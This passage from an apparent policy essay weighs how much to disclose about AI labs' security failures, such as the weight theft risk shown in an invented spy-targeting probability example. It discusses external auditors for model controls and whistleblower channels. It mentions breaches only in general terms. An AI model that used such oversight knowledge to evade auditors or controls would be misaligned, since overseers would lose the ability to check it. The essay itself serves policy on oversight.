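For software flaws, however, a clearance requirement would probably reduce sharing. The people who had to fix the faults in the Cathedral case worked for makers of business software, and the flaws in the Model Context Protocol software affected many suppliers. Few of these companies' engineers would have clearances, so most couldn't read the warnings. Security teams already have a lighter tool in the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how far a recipient may share information. The three agencies marked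 their October document "clear", which allows unlimited sharing, while stricter labels limit a warning to one organization or even to the people in the room. The labels have no legal force, but a statute could add a penalty for ignoring them, and clearances could then be reserved for intelligence.

### The case for publishing less

A government might object that even general results would guide foreign spies, and it would be partly right. Suppose a spy agency wants a model from any of six companies. Five of them each have a 10 percent chance of losing their weights in a single operation, and the sixth has a 60 percent chance (all figures invented).

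| What the agency knows and can afford | Chance of getting a model |
|---|---|
| One operation, company picked at random | 18 percent |
| One operation, and a regulator has published that one unnamed company failed its test | 18 percent |
| One operation, and the regulator has named the company | 60 percent |
| An operation against every company | 76 percent, with or without the name |

Naming the weak company more than triples the chance of success for an agency that can make only one attempt. If only the total number of failures is published, the agency can't tell which companies failed unless all six did. The total could still encourage an agency that had assumed all six were well protected. The richest attackers would gain the least from a name, because they can try every company anyway.

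Critics could also argue that outside scrutiny does little against attacks by states. Researchers in a bug bounty program can't bribe an employee or hide in a network for a year. In October, authorities arrested a man accused of bugging an executive conference room at OpenAI (he has pleaded not guilty), and no outside researcher has permission to test for that. Against the top class of attacker on RAND's scale, cleared testers with government help would find far more weaknesses than volunteers would.

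But a state will also use an easy way in if there is one. An unnamed Trump official told the Post that if a startup as new as Cathedral could get in, the Chinese might not be far behind. Lindner, an expert quoted by Fortune, concluded that if an online forum had gotten into Mythos, China already had. If that guess is correct, secrecy about the route would have protected nothing and kept other defenders from learning of it. Outside scrutiny also helps against criminals, whom companies rated at or just below SL3 can't yet be sure of stopping.

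### What each remedy would recover

Independent auditors with security clearances could recover the most scrutiny and learning, because they can see what outsiders can't. The United States is about to try a weaker version. On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: technical controls on models, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the others' reports.

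The companies have agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. The White House says they also "will aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by the January date, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no date by which an auditor must finish anything. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

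The audits' narrow scope is a bigger limit for security. The controls are meant to track what models can do and keep them from hacking other systems unexpectedly, so an auditor could approve all of them without checking whether a spy could copy the weights. The task force could fix this by adding theft to the audits, specifying which class of attacker each company should be able to stop, and clearing the auditors to read current intelligence. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief who chairs the task force, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. That could produce a common audit quickly, but the companies would be setting the standards they are audited against.

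Even a good audit would not inform the public, since the auditor reports to the board. Publishing the totals of tests passed and failed would tell the public something and give legislators a figure to ask about, as the old NRC failure rate did. But with so few companies, the figure would be unreliable. Suppose cleared testers run 12 tests a year and each has a 15 percent chance of ending in failure. With no change in security, there would be at most one failure in about 44 percent of years and three or more in about 26 percent, so a rise from one failure to three could easily be luck. The regulator could also improve the total by making the tests easier, unless it also published the class of attacker used in them.

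Publishing the full account after a delay would let others learn more from it. Anthropic says the route that Cathedral used is closed, so publication should now be fairly safe for Anthropic. But other companies may still be running the same software without the fix, so the delay should last until most customers have had time to install it, up to a fixed deadline. A delayed report would come too late for anyone attacked in the meantime, so it can't replace a private warning.

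An outside panel with the power to contest over-classification would help with documents that officials withhold out of habit or embarrassment. Its members would need access to the withheld text, which the Diablo Canyon challengers lacked when they disputed a list of titles. Its powers would need to cover unclassified documents too, because a panel limited to classified ones would have had no say over the White House's unclassified review framework. It should also be able to pick documents at random, so that it doesn't depend on requests from people who already know what to ask for.

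Protected channels for staff complaints would reveal faults that don't appear in any document. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general or federal authorities, but only if their job is to deal with those risks, so a technician who notices a broken alarm might not qualify. It also makes large developers offer an anonymous internal channel. A security rule should let any employee or contractor take restricted details to a cleared office outside the company, whether or not they have a clearance. Such a channel works only if the people who receive complaints handle them well, as the case of the sleeping guards at Peach Bottom showed. The office should have its own inspectors and be required to tell complainants what it did.

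Publishing a public version of each restricted report is the remedy that would take the least extra work, because companies and auditors will write the restricted version anyway. The public version could keep the same headings and give a reason for each cut, as under SB 53. Readers still couldn't judge whether the cuts were fair, so a cleared reviewer who had no part in writing the report would have to compare the two versions and state publicly whether the public one misrepresents the restricted one.
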